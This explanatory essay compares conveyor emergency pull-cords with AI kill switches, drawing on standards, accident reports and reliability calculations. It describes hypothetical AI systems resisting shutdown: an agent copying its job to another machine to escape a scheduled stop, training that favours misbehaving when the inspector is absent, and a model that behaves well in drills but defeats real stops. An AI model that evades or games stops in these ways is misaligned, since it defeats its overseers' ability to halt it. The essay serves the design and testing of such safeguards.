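# Conveyor Emergency Stop Pull-Cords as a Model for AI Kill Switches

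## How a conveyor pull-cord stops the belt, and what a learned controller is

A conveyor pull-cord is a rope that runs along the side of a conveyor belt and stops the belt when somebody pulls it. Mines, quarries, power stations and warehouses use them because a belt can run for hundreds of metres, and only people within arm's reach of a stop button can use it. Like all emergency stops, the cord takes a single action to trigger, overrides whatever else the machine is doing, and stays engaged until somebody resets it by hand.

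Writers on artificial intelligence often ask for a device of this kind, which they call a "kill switch", and lawmakers now use the phrase too. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, points to the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, and to the "stop" button in the European Union's AI Act. Perez thinks the image is misleading. Perez describes a range with the red button beside an escalator at one end, where the hazard is plain to see, the button is marked, and anyone present may press it. At the other end are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and may be able to get around attempts to stop them.

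A conveyor pull-cord is similar to an escalator's stop button. Whether an AI system can have the same kind of stop depends partly on what the cord does, which differs a little from what people think it does. It also depends on what changes when the machine being stopped can learn, plan, or run in several places at once.

### One pull, from hand to standstill

A pull-cord lets someone on the walkway beside a coal belt stop the belt. *FOUNDATIONS For Conveyor Safety* (Swinderman, Marti and Marshall, 2016), written for the equipment maker Martin Engineering, describes the usual layout. A sheathed steel cable passes through rings spaced two or three metres apart on the conveyor frame, with a switch box in the middle and up to about 50 metres of cable on either side.

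A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve go under a roller can grab the cable anywhere along that length. The European standard for bulk conveyors requires the switch to trip at a sideways pull of less than 125 newtons, roughly the weight of a 13-kilogram sack, and before the cable has moved 300 millimetres. The Australian force limit is lower, at 70 newtons. The general European limits for rope switches are looser, at 200 newtons and 400 millimetres, according to EUCHNER's *Rope pull switch RPS*, a manufacturer's guide.

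The cable pulls an arm on the switch. Once the arm has moved about 25 millimetres, or turned 20 to 25 degrees, a cam inside the box forces a pair of electrical contacts apart. These contacts are "normally closed", meaning that they touch and carry a small current while the belt runs. The cam must act through rigid parts. The first edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) emergency stop standard, *Safety of machinery* (1996), requires the contacts to separate as a direct result of the actuator's movement, without relying on a spring. Engineers call this positive opening. Springs can break, and contacts sometimes weld together. A rigid linkage applies the force of the worker's pull to the weld.

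In the simplest installations, the small current runs in a single loop through every switch along the belt. Austdac's *Pullkey Switch Type ESS3 User Manual* (2017) describes this arrangement, in which the switches in series control a contactor that controls the motor. A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that an electromagnet holds shut. If the loop breaks at any point, the electromagnet loses its current, the contactor springs open, and the motor loses power.

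Any stop has three parts. The trigger, here the rope and its switch, signals for the stop. The logic, here just a loop of wire and perhaps a relay, passes the signal on. The final element, here the contactor, removes the power. ISO makes the same division but calls the parts input, processing and output.

The motor is now off, but the momentum of tonnes of coal keeps the belt moving. How long it takes to stop depends on load, slope and brakes. Swinderman and colleagues put a normal controlled stop at 10 to 60 seconds, and an emergency stop at less than that but well above zero. They also calculate that a person caught in a belt moving at 1.5 metres a second, who needs one second to notice and react, is carried 1.5 metres into the machinery and probably can't reach the cord. Many belts run two or three times as fast.

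The safety handbook concludes that the cord mostly helps a second worker who is close by, or a worker who hears the start-up horn while standing in the wrong place. It also helps protect the conveyor, since an inspector who spots a fault can stop the belt without first walking back to the control room. In some ways, according to the handbook, the cord protects the equipment more than the people. The argument is based on reaction times rather than accident counts, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

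The switch latches, so its contacts stay open when the worker lets go of the cable, and pressing start at the control panel does nothing. Someone has to walk to the box and turn or press its reset. To have the line checked first, ISO asked in 1996 for the reset to be placed where a person can see the whole rope. Where the site makes that impracticable, it asked for instructions to inspect the machine along the rope's full length and find out why the switch tripped. A flag or light on the box often shows which switch it was. Resetting the switch closes the contacts, but the belt stays still until a separate start command, with its warning horn, restarts it. However, some mines in the United States and Australia may let the reset itself restart the belt.

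### Why a slack or broken rope also stops the belt

If you cut the string of a pull-string lamp, the lamp stays on. An emergency stop that worked this way would fail without anyone noticing until someone needed it.

The usual pull-cord avoids this because the belt can run only while the cable is tight. A spring at the far end keeps the cable under tension. In EUCHNER's design, that tension holds the switch in a centre position for running, with an off position on each side. Pulling the cable moves the switch to off, and so does a broken or loose cable, because the tension is lost. Honeywell's *Cable-Pull Switches* describes a similar design, in which a cam opens the contacts when the cable is "pulled, slackened, or broken". A cut wire or a dead supply also interrupts the electrical loop, just as a pull does. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because loss of power or signal causes the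 stop.

The drawback is false trips. Steel cable lengthens in the heat and shortens in the cold, so EUCHNER advises installing it at 20 °C and readjusting the trip point regularly. Falling material and ice also trip switches. Austdac sells a slack-rope version of its switch for sites with wide temperature swings or a shifting frame, but acknowledges that this version cannot detect a broken cord. A worker may therefore pull a cord that is no longer connected to the switch. The tensioned version detects a break but cannot distinguish a deliberate pull from a fault. Another arrangement can do both, but Austdac allows it only as part of a plant's control system. ISO's 1996 rule required a broken rope to generate a stop, with a concession for places where that may be difficult, such as open-cast mines. A buyer therefore can't assume that a pull-cord is fail-safe, because that depends on the model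 and on how the installer strung it.

Installers sometimes wire two contacts in series, so that if one sticks, the other still breaks the loop. But if the cam operates both contacts by pushing their levers, any fault that stops it from pushing disables both. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several supposedly separate safeguards. Austdac's wiring advice is to have the cam push one lever and release the other as the switch trips, so that one fault is less likely to disable both contacts.

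### What ISO requires of any emergency stop

The current edition of the standard, ISO 13850 *Safety of machinery* (2015), covers both buttons and ropes, whether the machine runs on electricity, hydraulic pressure or compressed air. It has been under periodic review since October 2025.

A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. ISO adds that a person should not have to think about the consequences when deciding to use the device. A worker who has to wonder whether pulling the cord will make things worse will hesitate, so the designer has to consider the consequences beforehand and make sure that the machine ends up in a safe state, where it does no further harm. For a conveyor, that state is nearly always standstill. The choice is less simple for a machine that holds a heavy workpiece in place with a magnet, and ISO notes that such magnets, and some brakes, may have to stay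 powered during the stop.

The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. ISO exempts functions that protect people in other ways, such as releasing someone trapped or suppressing fire. Once activated, the stop holds until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may take effect before the reset, and the reset itself may not start the machine. ISO (2006) listed manual reset and mechanical latching among the significant changes in the second edition, although the first edition had already required the command to hold until someone reset the device by hand.

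Each device normally stops the whole machine. If halting everything would create new dangers or needlessly disrupt production, designers may divide the plant into sections, but a person at the device must then be able to see which section it stops.

ISO also classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", which a designer may not substitute for guards. The cord works only after someone reacts, so it can't prevent the metre and a half of belt travel, whereas a guard over the roller is already in place. The standard doesn't apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and this exclusion may be the most important clause for some AI systems.

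### Three ways to stop a motor

Cutting the power is one way to stop a machine, and often a rough one. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains to users of its robot arms.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine coasts or drops its motion | Off |
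| 1 | The machine slows under control, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The machine slows under control and stands still | On |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. According to the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* page, category 2 is for changing the operating mode, not for danger. The reason bears directly on AI. A category 2 stop leaves the motor powered, so the motor stays still only as long as its controller keeps commanding it to. If the controller is faulty, the motor is still under its control.

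The choice between category 0 and category 1 depends on what a sudden loss of power does. In a category 0 stop the belt coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the zone until the coasting is over. In a category 1 stop the control system brakes the belt first, and then the power is cut. Schneider Electric does not class the controlled braking as safety-relevant. The protection comes from the power cut, which wenglor describes as a time-delayed disconnection. If a timer makes the cut, a controller that brakes badly gets only a few more seconds of power. Those seconds are tolerable with a belt, but if a system could use them to do something else, a designer would want to know how many there are and what the system can reach in that time.

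### Where the tidy picture goes wrong

The pull-cord does not itself physically disconnect the motor, and it does involve the control system, although people tend to describe it otherwise.

The switch on the conveyor frame usually breaks only the small control current. The motor's power runs through a separate contactor, which opens when its magnet loses that current. A contactor can weld shut, and a wiring fault can re-energize its magnet, so nobody may treat a pulled cord as permission to climb into the machine. Before repair work, the rules require lockout, in which a worker opens a switch that physically separates the supply conductors, padlocks it and keeps the key, to prevent the machine from restarting during the repair. The US mine safety regulator, MSHA, tells miners in *Working in Proximity to Belt Conveyors* never to lock out with belt switches, because these do not disconnect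 power conductors. OSHA's general workplace rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, defines an energy isolating device as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy, and expressly excludes push buttons and other control-circuit devices.

The pull-cord system may also share parts with the belt's normal controls. In an annex to the 1996 standard, ISO counts contactors, valves and brakes as part of the emergency stop equipment even when the machine also uses them in normal operation. The contactor that opens when a worker pulls the cord may be the same one that starts the belt. In such a plant, the trigger and the logic are independent of normal control, but the final element, the contactor, is shared.

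The stop logic is also no longer always hard-wired. In 2008 CEMA, the American trade body for conveyor makers, recommended hard-wired stop circuits that do not depend on solid-state or logic devices, but it also allowed approved networks if the system keeps an indelible record of programming changes. Austdac makes versions of its switch for transmitters that send coded messages to a control system instead of breaking a circuit. Swinderman and colleagues argue that network technology has become as reliable as hard wiring and better at reporting faults. They give no failure figures, but their claim fairly describes where the industry was heading.

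A programmable stop can still count as independent of the machine's control program if its safety logic runs on its own hardware with its own fixed program, and the everyday controller cannot alter it. For the comparison with AI, the useful distinction is therefore whether a stop contains anything trained, not whether it uses wire or software. A non-learned stop has no trained component anywhere from trigger to cut-off and needs no cooperation from the controller. A loop of wire qualifies, and so does a short safety program that an engineer wrote and can check line by line.

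### What a learned controller is

An ordinary conveyor runs on rules that a person wrote. For example, the belt stops if the next belt downstream has stopped, and an alarm sounds if the motor is too hot. An engineer can read the rules and know what the belt will do. Emergency stops don't change the rules, however many there are.

A learned controller chooses actions using a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. During training, a computer shows the model examples, or lets it act and scores the results, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it is difficult to work out from the weights. A model that sets belt speed from camera images is a learned controller. So is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, when its text determines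 what a computer does next.

The model only produces outputs. Given an image of the belt, the speed model returns a number, say 2.4, and a separate program sends that number to the motor drive. Given a description of a task, a language model returns text, which may include a command to delete a file. A separate program reads the text, runs any command in it, and feeds the result back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. A model joined to a program that carries out its outputs is an agent. Perez describes agents in the field as language models combined with tools, actuators, login credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users.

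However capable a model is, its output can't move a machine or delete a file unless a program carries it out. A pull-cord for AI can therefore act on that program, or on the power and access it depends on, and needs no learned parts even though the controller it stops is learned.

If a typed instruction to stop reaches the model as just another input, whether anything stops depends on what the model outputs next. This resembles a category 2 stop, in which the power stays on and the controller keeps the machine still. A typed instruction may work nearly every time, but it isn't an emergency stop under ISO's definition.

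The separation can also make a learned controller harder to stop. A conveyor has its motor in one known place, but one set of weights can serve many running programs at once, and a program may already have started other jobs that no longer need the model. There may therefore be several equivalents of the conveyor's contactor, with different owners.

### Three forms of adaptation

A conveyor belt behaves the same way however often people stop it, but a learned controller and the people around it may not. Adaptation here means any change in behaviour in response to the stop. It can happen through training, through planning within a task, or through the people who run the system.

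Training adapts a model by changing its weights. Imagine a model that sets belt speed and earns reward for every tonne delivered. An inspector pulls the cord whenever the belt runs dangerously fast, and no tonnes arrive while it is stopped. Over many rounds of training, the weights shift towards speeds just below the one that provokes a pull, which is harmless and roughly what the inspector wanted. But if the model's inputs reveal which shifts the inspector works, the same training will favour running fast on the others. Neither result requires anything like resentment of the cord, because stops reduce reward and training shifts the model towards behaviour that earns more.

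Adaptation by planning happens within a single task and doesn't change the weights. Suppose an agent must convert a large archive of files by morning, and finds among them a note that an administrator's script will end all its processes at six o'clock. It might sensibly convert the most important files first. It might also copy the job to another machine where the script doesn't run. The agent can respond in these ways even if it has never been stopped before, as long as it knows a stop is coming, has an objective the stop would interrupt, and has enough access to act. Perez regards the possibility that a system may act strategically against its own interruption as what is new about agentic AI.

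The people who run a system also adapt to its emergency stop, even when no AI is involved. Swinderman and colleagues print a photograph of a pull-cord switch that staff had deliberately disabled because wild goats kept nibbling the cable, and every nibble stopped the conveyor. The switch was working as its designers intended. The same could happen to an AI kill switch, because a stop that interrupts useful work too often gives its owners a reason to remove it. Workers also use the cord as a handy off-switch for inspections and minor repairs, a common practice that the handbook calls unfortunate.

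### The features to look for

Six features of the cord are worth holding up against learned controllers: separateness, removal of power, fail-safe design, reach, latching and testing.

A separate stop has its trigger and logic outside the thing it stops. An agent with administrator credentials might be able to edit its own stop mechanism, which a belt can't do. Removing power has a less obvious meaning for software. The equivalent of motor current could be electricity, computing time, network access or passwords, and cutting off one may leave the others intact. A fail-safe stop would halt an agent whenever an expected signal went missing, instead of letting it run until an order to stop arrived.

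On a conveyor, who can reach the cord depends on where it runs and who walks beside it. Most software has no equivalent of that walkway, so somebody has to decide who can trigger the stop and how they would know it is needed. Latching also conflicts with common practice in computing. Operators commonly set up servers to restart a program automatically after it dies, so a stop without a latch might last a few seconds.

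Testing is the feature most vulnerable to adaptation by the controller. Maintenance staff periodically operate the stop to reveal hidden faults, and they treat the result of this proof test as evidence of whether the stop will work in the next emergency. That inference is reasonable for a rope and a cam, which respond the same way whatever the reason for the pull. A learned controller may receive different inputs in a scheduled test than in an emergency, and can behave differently as a result.

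## What inspections, accidents and surveys show about stops on machines

In 1995 MSHA, the US mine safety regulator, tested more than 1,100 conveyor pull-cord systems, and about 2% failed. It then warned mine operators about five faults. Martin Engineering's safety handbook summarizes the source of these figures, a news item by Bob Drake in the August 1995 issue of the trade magazine *Rock Products*.

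### Five faults that leave the belt running

On some conveyors, spilled material had built up around the pull-cord switch and kept it from stopping the belt. Some cords had snapped or were too slack. In some switches, the bearing had seized where the shaft enters the box, and in others the electrical switch inside the box had failed. Some installers had wired the switch or its control circuit incorrectly.

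A belt can carry coal for months with any of these faults, and people walking past have little reason to suspect one. Broken cords are surprising on this list because a tensioned pull-cord is supposed to stop the belt when it breaks. Either some of these conveyors had switches that could not detect a break, or the switches were too stiff to turn when the cord lost tension.

Four of the five faults are in the trigger, and the fifth is in the wiring. Contactors aren't on the list, possibly because a contactor often starts and stops the belt in ordinary work too, so people would notice a bad one within a shift, while the cord's switch may not move between tests. If that is right, sharing the final element with the normal controls has a benefit as well as a drawback.

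The 2% is a rough figure. Martin Engineering doesn't report how MSHA chose the conveyors or how many failures each fault caused, and the check is three decades old. It is also unclear what the percentage counts, because the handbook refers to 2% of systems, while Martin Engineering's short web article *Improve Conveyor Safety with Emergency Stop Switches* gives 2% as the failure rate of the switches. The difference matters on a long belt, which has many switches. A conveyor a kilometre long needs about ten, and if each has an independent 2% chance of not working, about 18% of such conveyors have at least one stretch where pulling the cord does nothing.

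Later inspections found problems with the testing as well. In 2003 the mines department in Queensland, Australia, reported that most testers pulled the wire in only one direction, as hard as it took to trip the switch. A cord with a stiff bearing may pass such a test even though a worker with one free hand might not be able to pull it hard enough. In the United States, MSHA's 2012 letter *Examination, Testing, and Maintenance of Conveyor Belt Emergency Stop Devices* requires coal mine operators to examine and test the switches at least once a month. It cites a 2009 ruling that testers must operate the switch, not just look at it.

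A pull-cord that stops the belt can still be dangerous if resetting its switch restarts the belt. Ezel's *Secretary of Labor v. Wolf Mountain Coal, Inc*, a legal website's copy of a 2015 mine-safety decision, describes an inspection at a Montana coal plant in May 2014. The inspector had an employee pull the cord on every conveyor, and each belt stopped immediately. When the employee reset the switch on one of them, the belt started moving again right away. It should have stayed still until somebody restarted it from another location. The employee had been crouching beside the conveyor to reach the switch, a position that would put a person within about a foot of the belt.

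The plant tested its cords every week, four times as often as the rules required, most recently seven days earlier. The judge upheld the violation but found no negligence, and cut the proposed penalty from $207 to $100. A test that ends when the belt stops would not have revealed this fault. The equivalent for software would be to stop a program and confirm that it had stopped, without checking whether it restarted.

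### Stops that were missing, out of reach or unused

Some conveyors have no pull-cord. MSHA's *Conveyor Safety Features Should Not Be Options* says that, according to manufacturers, buyers commonly cut safety features, including pull-cords and stop buttons, from their orders to save money.

In May 2014 a 20-year-old worker died at a sand plant near Seagraves, Texas, after he fell onto a mobile conveyor while unloading sand from a rail car into a truck. The truck's driver got out of the cab and found him caught in the belt. MSHA's *Final Report* on the accident blames management for failing to provide "emergency stop devices and/or railings", which doesn't specify which of the two would have saved him. If only one could be installed, I would put more faith in the railings, because the belt could run at 700 feet a minute, or about 3.6 metres a second.

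 The employer later installed both.

A year earlier, a mechanic died at a gypsum mine near Shamrock, Texas, where a mobile crusher's emergency stop was out of his reach. A large rock had jammed the crusher's discharge belt, and he was trying to break it up with an air hammer while the engine ran. When the rock came loose, the belt started moving and pulled him in. According to MSHA's *Final Report* on the death, the crusher's own controls had no emergency stop. The only one was a red button on a handheld remote control, which was in the cab of a loader that a colleague was driving elsewhere on the site. The worker who found the mechanic had to run to the loader to get the crusher stopped.

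MSHA did not treat the missing stop button as the root cause. The mine had a procedure for this kind of repair, in which the mechanic removes both engine keys and locks them together, but nobody had followed it. A button within arm's length might not have helped a man who was already reaching into the belt when it moved, but it would have given anyone who came by a way to stop the machine.

A working pull-cord can still fail to cover a conveyor's most dangerous places. Martin Engineering often sees cords that end before the pulleys at the two ends of the belt, where a significant number of accidents happen because workers clean and maintain them. The handbook recommends running the cable all the way around the conveyor.

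People may not use a stop even when it is within reach. When a person died on an escalator in Boston in February 2026, riders passed a stop button without pressing it, although Perez treats the red button beside an escalator as the easy case. A manual stop works only if someone recognizes the emergency, knows that the button is there, and feels entitled to press it. The same would be true for an AI system's operators, who may be looking at a log file, where trouble is much harder to recognize than on an escalator.

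### What happens in the first second

Even if everything works and a person reacts, the belt in the handbook's example moves 1.5 metres, or five feet, in the second it takes to react. MSHA's *Conveyor Entanglement* (2025) treats that speed, 300 feet a minute, as typical. According to Tomlinson's *Conveyor danger*, a trade report from about twenty years ago, the belts in fatal accidents often ran at 300 to 500 feet a minute. The report counted 21 US miners killed by conveyors in six years, most often while they were trying to clear material from a roller or pulley with the belt running.

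A conveyor belt keeps moving while it brakes. If it slows evenly, its average speed during braking is half its starting speed, so a belt moving at 5 metres a second travels another 25 metres if it takes 10 seconds to stop, and 75 metres if it takes 30 seconds.

| Belt speed | Travel in a one-second reaction | Further travel, 10-second stop | Further travel, 30-second stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (300 ft/min) | 1.5 m | 8 m | 23 m |
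| 2.5 m/s (500 ft/min) | 2.5 m | 13 m | 38 m |
| 5 m/s (about 1,000 ft/min) | 5 m | 25 m | 75 m |

The stopping times in the table are assumptions, since the handbook gives no figure for an emergency stop. A short belt with a good brake may stop in much less time than the table lists, and a belt that coasts won't slow evenly.

Better brakes would shrink the last two columns but not the reaction distance, the 1.5 metres the belt travels before somebody pulls the cord. An arm is shorter than that, so even a belt that stopped the instant somebody pulled the cord would usually stop too late for someone whose sleeve had just gone under a roller, which is why guards come first.

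The same calculation works for an AI agent, with actions in place of metres. If an agent runs one command a second and its operator needs a minute to notice a problem and decide to act, the agent will have run 60 commands before the stop begins. Jobs it has already started on other machines may continue afterwards, much as the belt coasts. If one of those commands can delete a customer database, a faster stop is the wrong thing to spend money on. The equivalent of a guard is to withhold permission to delete the database.

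### Why people take guards off

Guards have a weakness that the cord mostly escapes, because they get in the way of work.

At a gravel pit in Missouri, wet sand kept building up on a conveyor's tail pulley, making the belt run crooked and spill its load. Miners had to remove the pulley's guard to clean it, and they did this so often that they seldom put the guard back. In July 2020 the belt caught a loader operator's arm, and he died a week later. MSHA's *July 29, 2020 Fatality* records that the guard was leaning against the pulley. Nobody saw the accident, so investigators could not establish exactly how the belt caught him.

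Besides retraining everyone, the mine operator redesigned the guard so that workers could put it back more easily, and planned shields to keep sand off the pulley. Both changes would make removing the guard less tempting, and the shields would also remove much of the need to do so.

At another Missouri mine, metal panels guarded an area containing three pulleys, and the operator had hung them on straight pins so that people could lift them off easily. A worker died there in February 2021 when his coat, which had a broken zip, caught in a pulley that had no guard of its own. MSHA's *February 8, 2021 Fatality* adds that a colleague had seen the panels in place that morning. Other miners had repeatedly warned the man about cleaning under running belts. The miners had training in locking out machines before working on them, but the company hadn't given them any locks.

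Some machines have a built-in way to override their safeguards. Claims Journal (2017) reports that a miner named Osborne died when a continuous miner, a machine that cuts coal with a rotating drum, pinned him against the mine wall. The machine could sense a worker's electronic tag and shut itself down if the worker came too close, but somebody had switched on the override for that emergency stop, so it could no longer detect him in the danger zone. Red and green lights should have alternated to show that the protection was off, but they did not. The case involved an automatic stop and no conveyor, but it shows how an override can disable a working safeguard without anybody nearby noticing.

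### How common this is

Accident reports can't show how often people bypass safeguards without getting hurt. The best numbers on this come from a survey that Germany's statutory accident insurers, known as DGUV, ran between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* draws on 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety professionals. "Defeating" a safeguard means disabling it or working around it.

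On average, respondents estimated that people defeat the safeguards on 27.2% of machines: 17.2% temporarily, for a particular job, and 10% permanently. DGUV regards the latter group as especially dangerous because those machines also endanger people who don't know that the protection is gone.

People defeat safeguards more often when the safeguards get in their way. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards, such as fences, and 14.9% for what DGUV calls protective devices, such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which workers generally find less of a hindrance. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults as the jobs involved, followed by setting up and repairing machines. These jobs fit the same explanation, because they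 tend to require somebody to watch the machine closely while it moves.

Managers often know when a safeguard has been defeated. Just over half of the respondents had come across such a case, and only 16.9% answered with a clear no. Where managers tolerated the practice, at least in some circumstances, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. The gap was proportionally wider for permanent defeating, at 10.9% against 5.7%. Accidents caused by defeating were also about twice as common in companies that tolerated it, at 36.8% against 17.9%.

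DGUV reads this as evidence that management has a huge influence, which is plausible, but the survey can't establish it. A company with badly designed machines may have both more defeated guards and more managers who have given up objecting. The same person also answered both questions, and a safety officer who looks hard for defeated safeguards will probably find more of them and more managers who knew.

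The percentages are also rough for other reasons. They are respondents' estimates, not counts of machines. DGUV recruited people through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which probably attracted those who already cared about the subject. The average also gives each respondent's estimate equal weight, however many machines the company has. An earlier German study, published in 2006, found that people bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show whether the situation has improved, although 57.3% of the later respondents believed it had.

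The survey also covers safeguards in general and gives no figure for pull-cords or emergency stop buttons. Its pattern suggests that people defeat cords less often than movable guards, since a cord doesn't slow anyone down unless it is pulled. The exception is a cord that keeps causing false trips, like the one the goats nibbled.

This suggests that the most valuable safeguards for AI systems may also be the hardest to keep in place. People have no reason to remove a kill switch that sits idle. Requiring an agent to get a person's approval before each risky command is more like using a movable guard, because it prevents harm but interrupts the work every time. People who have to click "approve" two hundred times a day will look for a way to avoid the requests, and their managers may well know that they do.

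### Separate from the machine, but still within reach

The people in these cases wanted to get on with their work, but in 2017 attackers deliberately targeted a safety system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's programmable safety controllers were computers, separate from the ordinary control system, that shut the process down if it became dangerous. The attackers tried to reprogram them with malware later named Triton.

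According to FireEye, the security company that described the attack that December, the attempt went wrong when some of the safety controllers detected a fault and went into their safe state, which shut the plant down and led its owner to investigate. The fail-safe design therefore worked even while somebody was tampering with the controllers.

The safety controllers had their own hardware and program, so a fault in the ordinary control system could not have disabled them. But the attackers could reach them over a network, through a computer that engineers used to program them. Unlike a loop of wire, a programmable stop has a program that someone could rewrite remotely, so its independence also depends on who can change that program and from where. An AI agent with access to the same network and the right passwords would be in much the same position as the attackers, whether or not it had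 any reason to use that access.

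## What routine testing proves about a stop, and when the proof fails

A pull-cord may go years without an emergency, so most of the evidence that it works comes from tests. Reliability engineers have a standard method for using a testing schedule to estimate the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a stop doesn't work when somebody needs it. The method works for ropes and contactors, but not for a system that can tell a test from an emergency.

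### How long a fault stays hidden

If the bearing in a pull-cord switch seizes in March and the next test is in December, the belt runs for nine months with a cord that can't stop it, and nobody knows. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, shows how to average over such gaps.

Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults appear, in faults per year, and τ the time between tests, in years. Just after a successful test, the chance that the stop is broken is zero. At a time t after the test, the chance is about λt, as long as λt is small. It climbs in a nearly straight line to λτ just before the next test, then drops back to zero. The average height of that line is half its peak:

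average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

This is also the share of time the stop is broken without anyone knowing, so an inspector who tries many cords at a random moment can estimate it directly.

If the owners in the 1995 mine check tested their cords once a year, the 2% failure figure means that λτ/2 is 0.02 and τ is 1, so the fault rate is 0.04 a year, or one fault per cord every 25 years. (If the 2% had come from the yearly tests themselves, the rate would be only 0.02, because those tests would find a whole year's faults.) Testing the same cords every month lowers the probability that a cord fails in an emergency to 0.04 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.0017, which is one emergency in 600 instead of one in 50.

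The formula depends on what the engineering textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* calls "perfect periodic test and repair". Real tests miss faults, such as the stiff cords that the Queensland testers could have passed. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) counts these missed faults separately, as "residual" failures.

Even a few faults that the test misses can undo the benefit of frequent testing. Suppose the monthly test catches nine faults in ten, and the rest remain until the plant replaces the switch after ten years. The faults that the test catches add about 0.0015 to the average chance that the cord fails when pulled. The others appear at a rate of 0.004 a year, but they accumulate for ten years instead of a month, so they add 0.004 × 10 ÷ 2, or 0.02. The cord is then no more dependable than it was under yearly tests, despite the monthly ones.

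Repair time also matters if the belt keeps running while the stop is broken. At 0.04 faults a year, waiting a week for a new switch after each fault adds nearly 0.0008 to the fraction of time the stop doesn't work, about half of what hidden faults add under monthly testing.

### Why a second cord helps less than it should

Instead of testing more often, a plant could install a second channel, meaning a separate cord, switch and contactor that can stop the belt alone. The belt then fails to stop in an emergency only if both channels are broken. If they fail independently, the chance of that at time t is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. With yearly tests, the average is about 0.0005, nearly forty times lower than with one channel.

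*PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses timelines to illustrate where the 3 in the formula comes from. A single failure comes, on average, halfway through the interval between tests and leaves half of it unprotected. When two channels both fail, the second failure comes on average two-thirds of the way through, so only a third of the interval is unprotected.

Few pairs of cords are fully independent, however. Spilled coal can bury both switches, and the same electrician can wire both of them wrongly. Engineers usually assume that a share β of each channel's faults comes from events that disable both channels at once. A second channel gives no protection against these events, so they add βλτ/2 to the probability that the stop fails. If β is 10%, they add 0.002, about four times the contribution from independent failures. Similarly, in Lundteigen and Rausand's example of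 three pressure sensors, any two of which can call for a stop, common causes account for about 87% of the failure probability.

| Arrangement, at 0.04 faults a year per channel | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.02 |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.0017 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, fully independent | 0.0005 |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 10% common cause | 0.0024 |
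| Three channels, tested yearly, 10% common cause | 0.0020 |
| Two channels, tested monthly, 10% common cause | 0.0002 |

A third channel barely helps because it doesn't protect against events that disable every channel. Monthly testing helps because it also shortens the time a common-cause fault can stay hidden. In this example, one cord tested monthly is a better choice than two tested yearly.

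### What 300 passes show

Fault rates usually come from the records of many similar devices. A new kind of stop has no such records, so its owner's only evidence may be a run of successful tests.

If a stop fails with probability p each time, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 1% failure probability and 300 tests, that is 0.049. A stop that fails more than 1% of the time therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. After 300 straight passes, statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. This bound is about three divided by the number of consecutive passes.

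For one cord, 300 monthly tests take 25 years, but a site with fifty cords of the same type can complete them in six months. Supporting a figure as low as 0.0017 in this way would take about 1,800 passes. Scheduled tests overstate the risk in an emergency because they come at the end of an interval, when a fault has had the longest time to appear. At a random moment, a cord is only about half as likely to be dead.

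All of this treats a test as a fair sample of emergencies, which is reasonable for a belt that cannot tell them apart.

### When the system can tell a test from an emergency

A shutdown drill for an AI agent might come at ten o'clock on the first Monday of the month, in a test environment full of invented customer names. A real stop might interrupt a long job after the operator has sent several worried messages.

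Let d be the probability that the system recognizes a real demand as real, and r the probability that it then defeats the stop. The stop can now fail in two ways. Its equipment may be broken, with probability p. Or the equipment may work, with probability 1 − p, and the system defeats it anyway, with probability d × r. Adding the two gives:

probability of failure on demand = p + (1 − p)dr

For the monthly-tested cord, p is 0.0017. If the system recognizes half of all real demands and defeats the stop in a tenth of those, dr is 0.05 and the total is about 0.052, roughly thirty times p. These values of d and r are invented, but even if dr were only 0.005, the total would be about four times p.

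The usual remedies don't reduce the new term, dr. Weekly testing reduces only p. If the system can reach a second channel as easily as the first, one action may defeat both, which would be a common-cause failure with β close to 100%.

Passed tests don't help if the system can tell drills from real demands and behaves well in every drill. It could pass 300 drills, or 30,000, and still defeat the stop in 5% of real demands (dr = 0.05). If it couldn't tell drills from real demands, it would defeat the stop in 5% of drills too, and 60 drills would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem.

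A system that tries to defeat only real stops is easier to catch if it sometimes mistakes a drill for one. Suppose it mistakes one drill in five for a real stop and defeats a tenth of those. Then 2% of drills fail, and about 150 drills should be enough to reveal the interference. A system that interferes only when the signs of a real stop are overwhelming would make fewer such mistakes, but it would also let more real stops succeed.

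Engineers' calculations already account for failures that testing doesn't reduce. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that the PDS method, a Norwegian approach to the reliability of safety systems, includes a separate probability of "test-independent failure" in the total. The dr term fits there, but an estimate of dr could go out of date as soon as the developer retrains the model, whereas switches of the same make tend to fail in the same ways for years.

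### Whether AI models recognize tests

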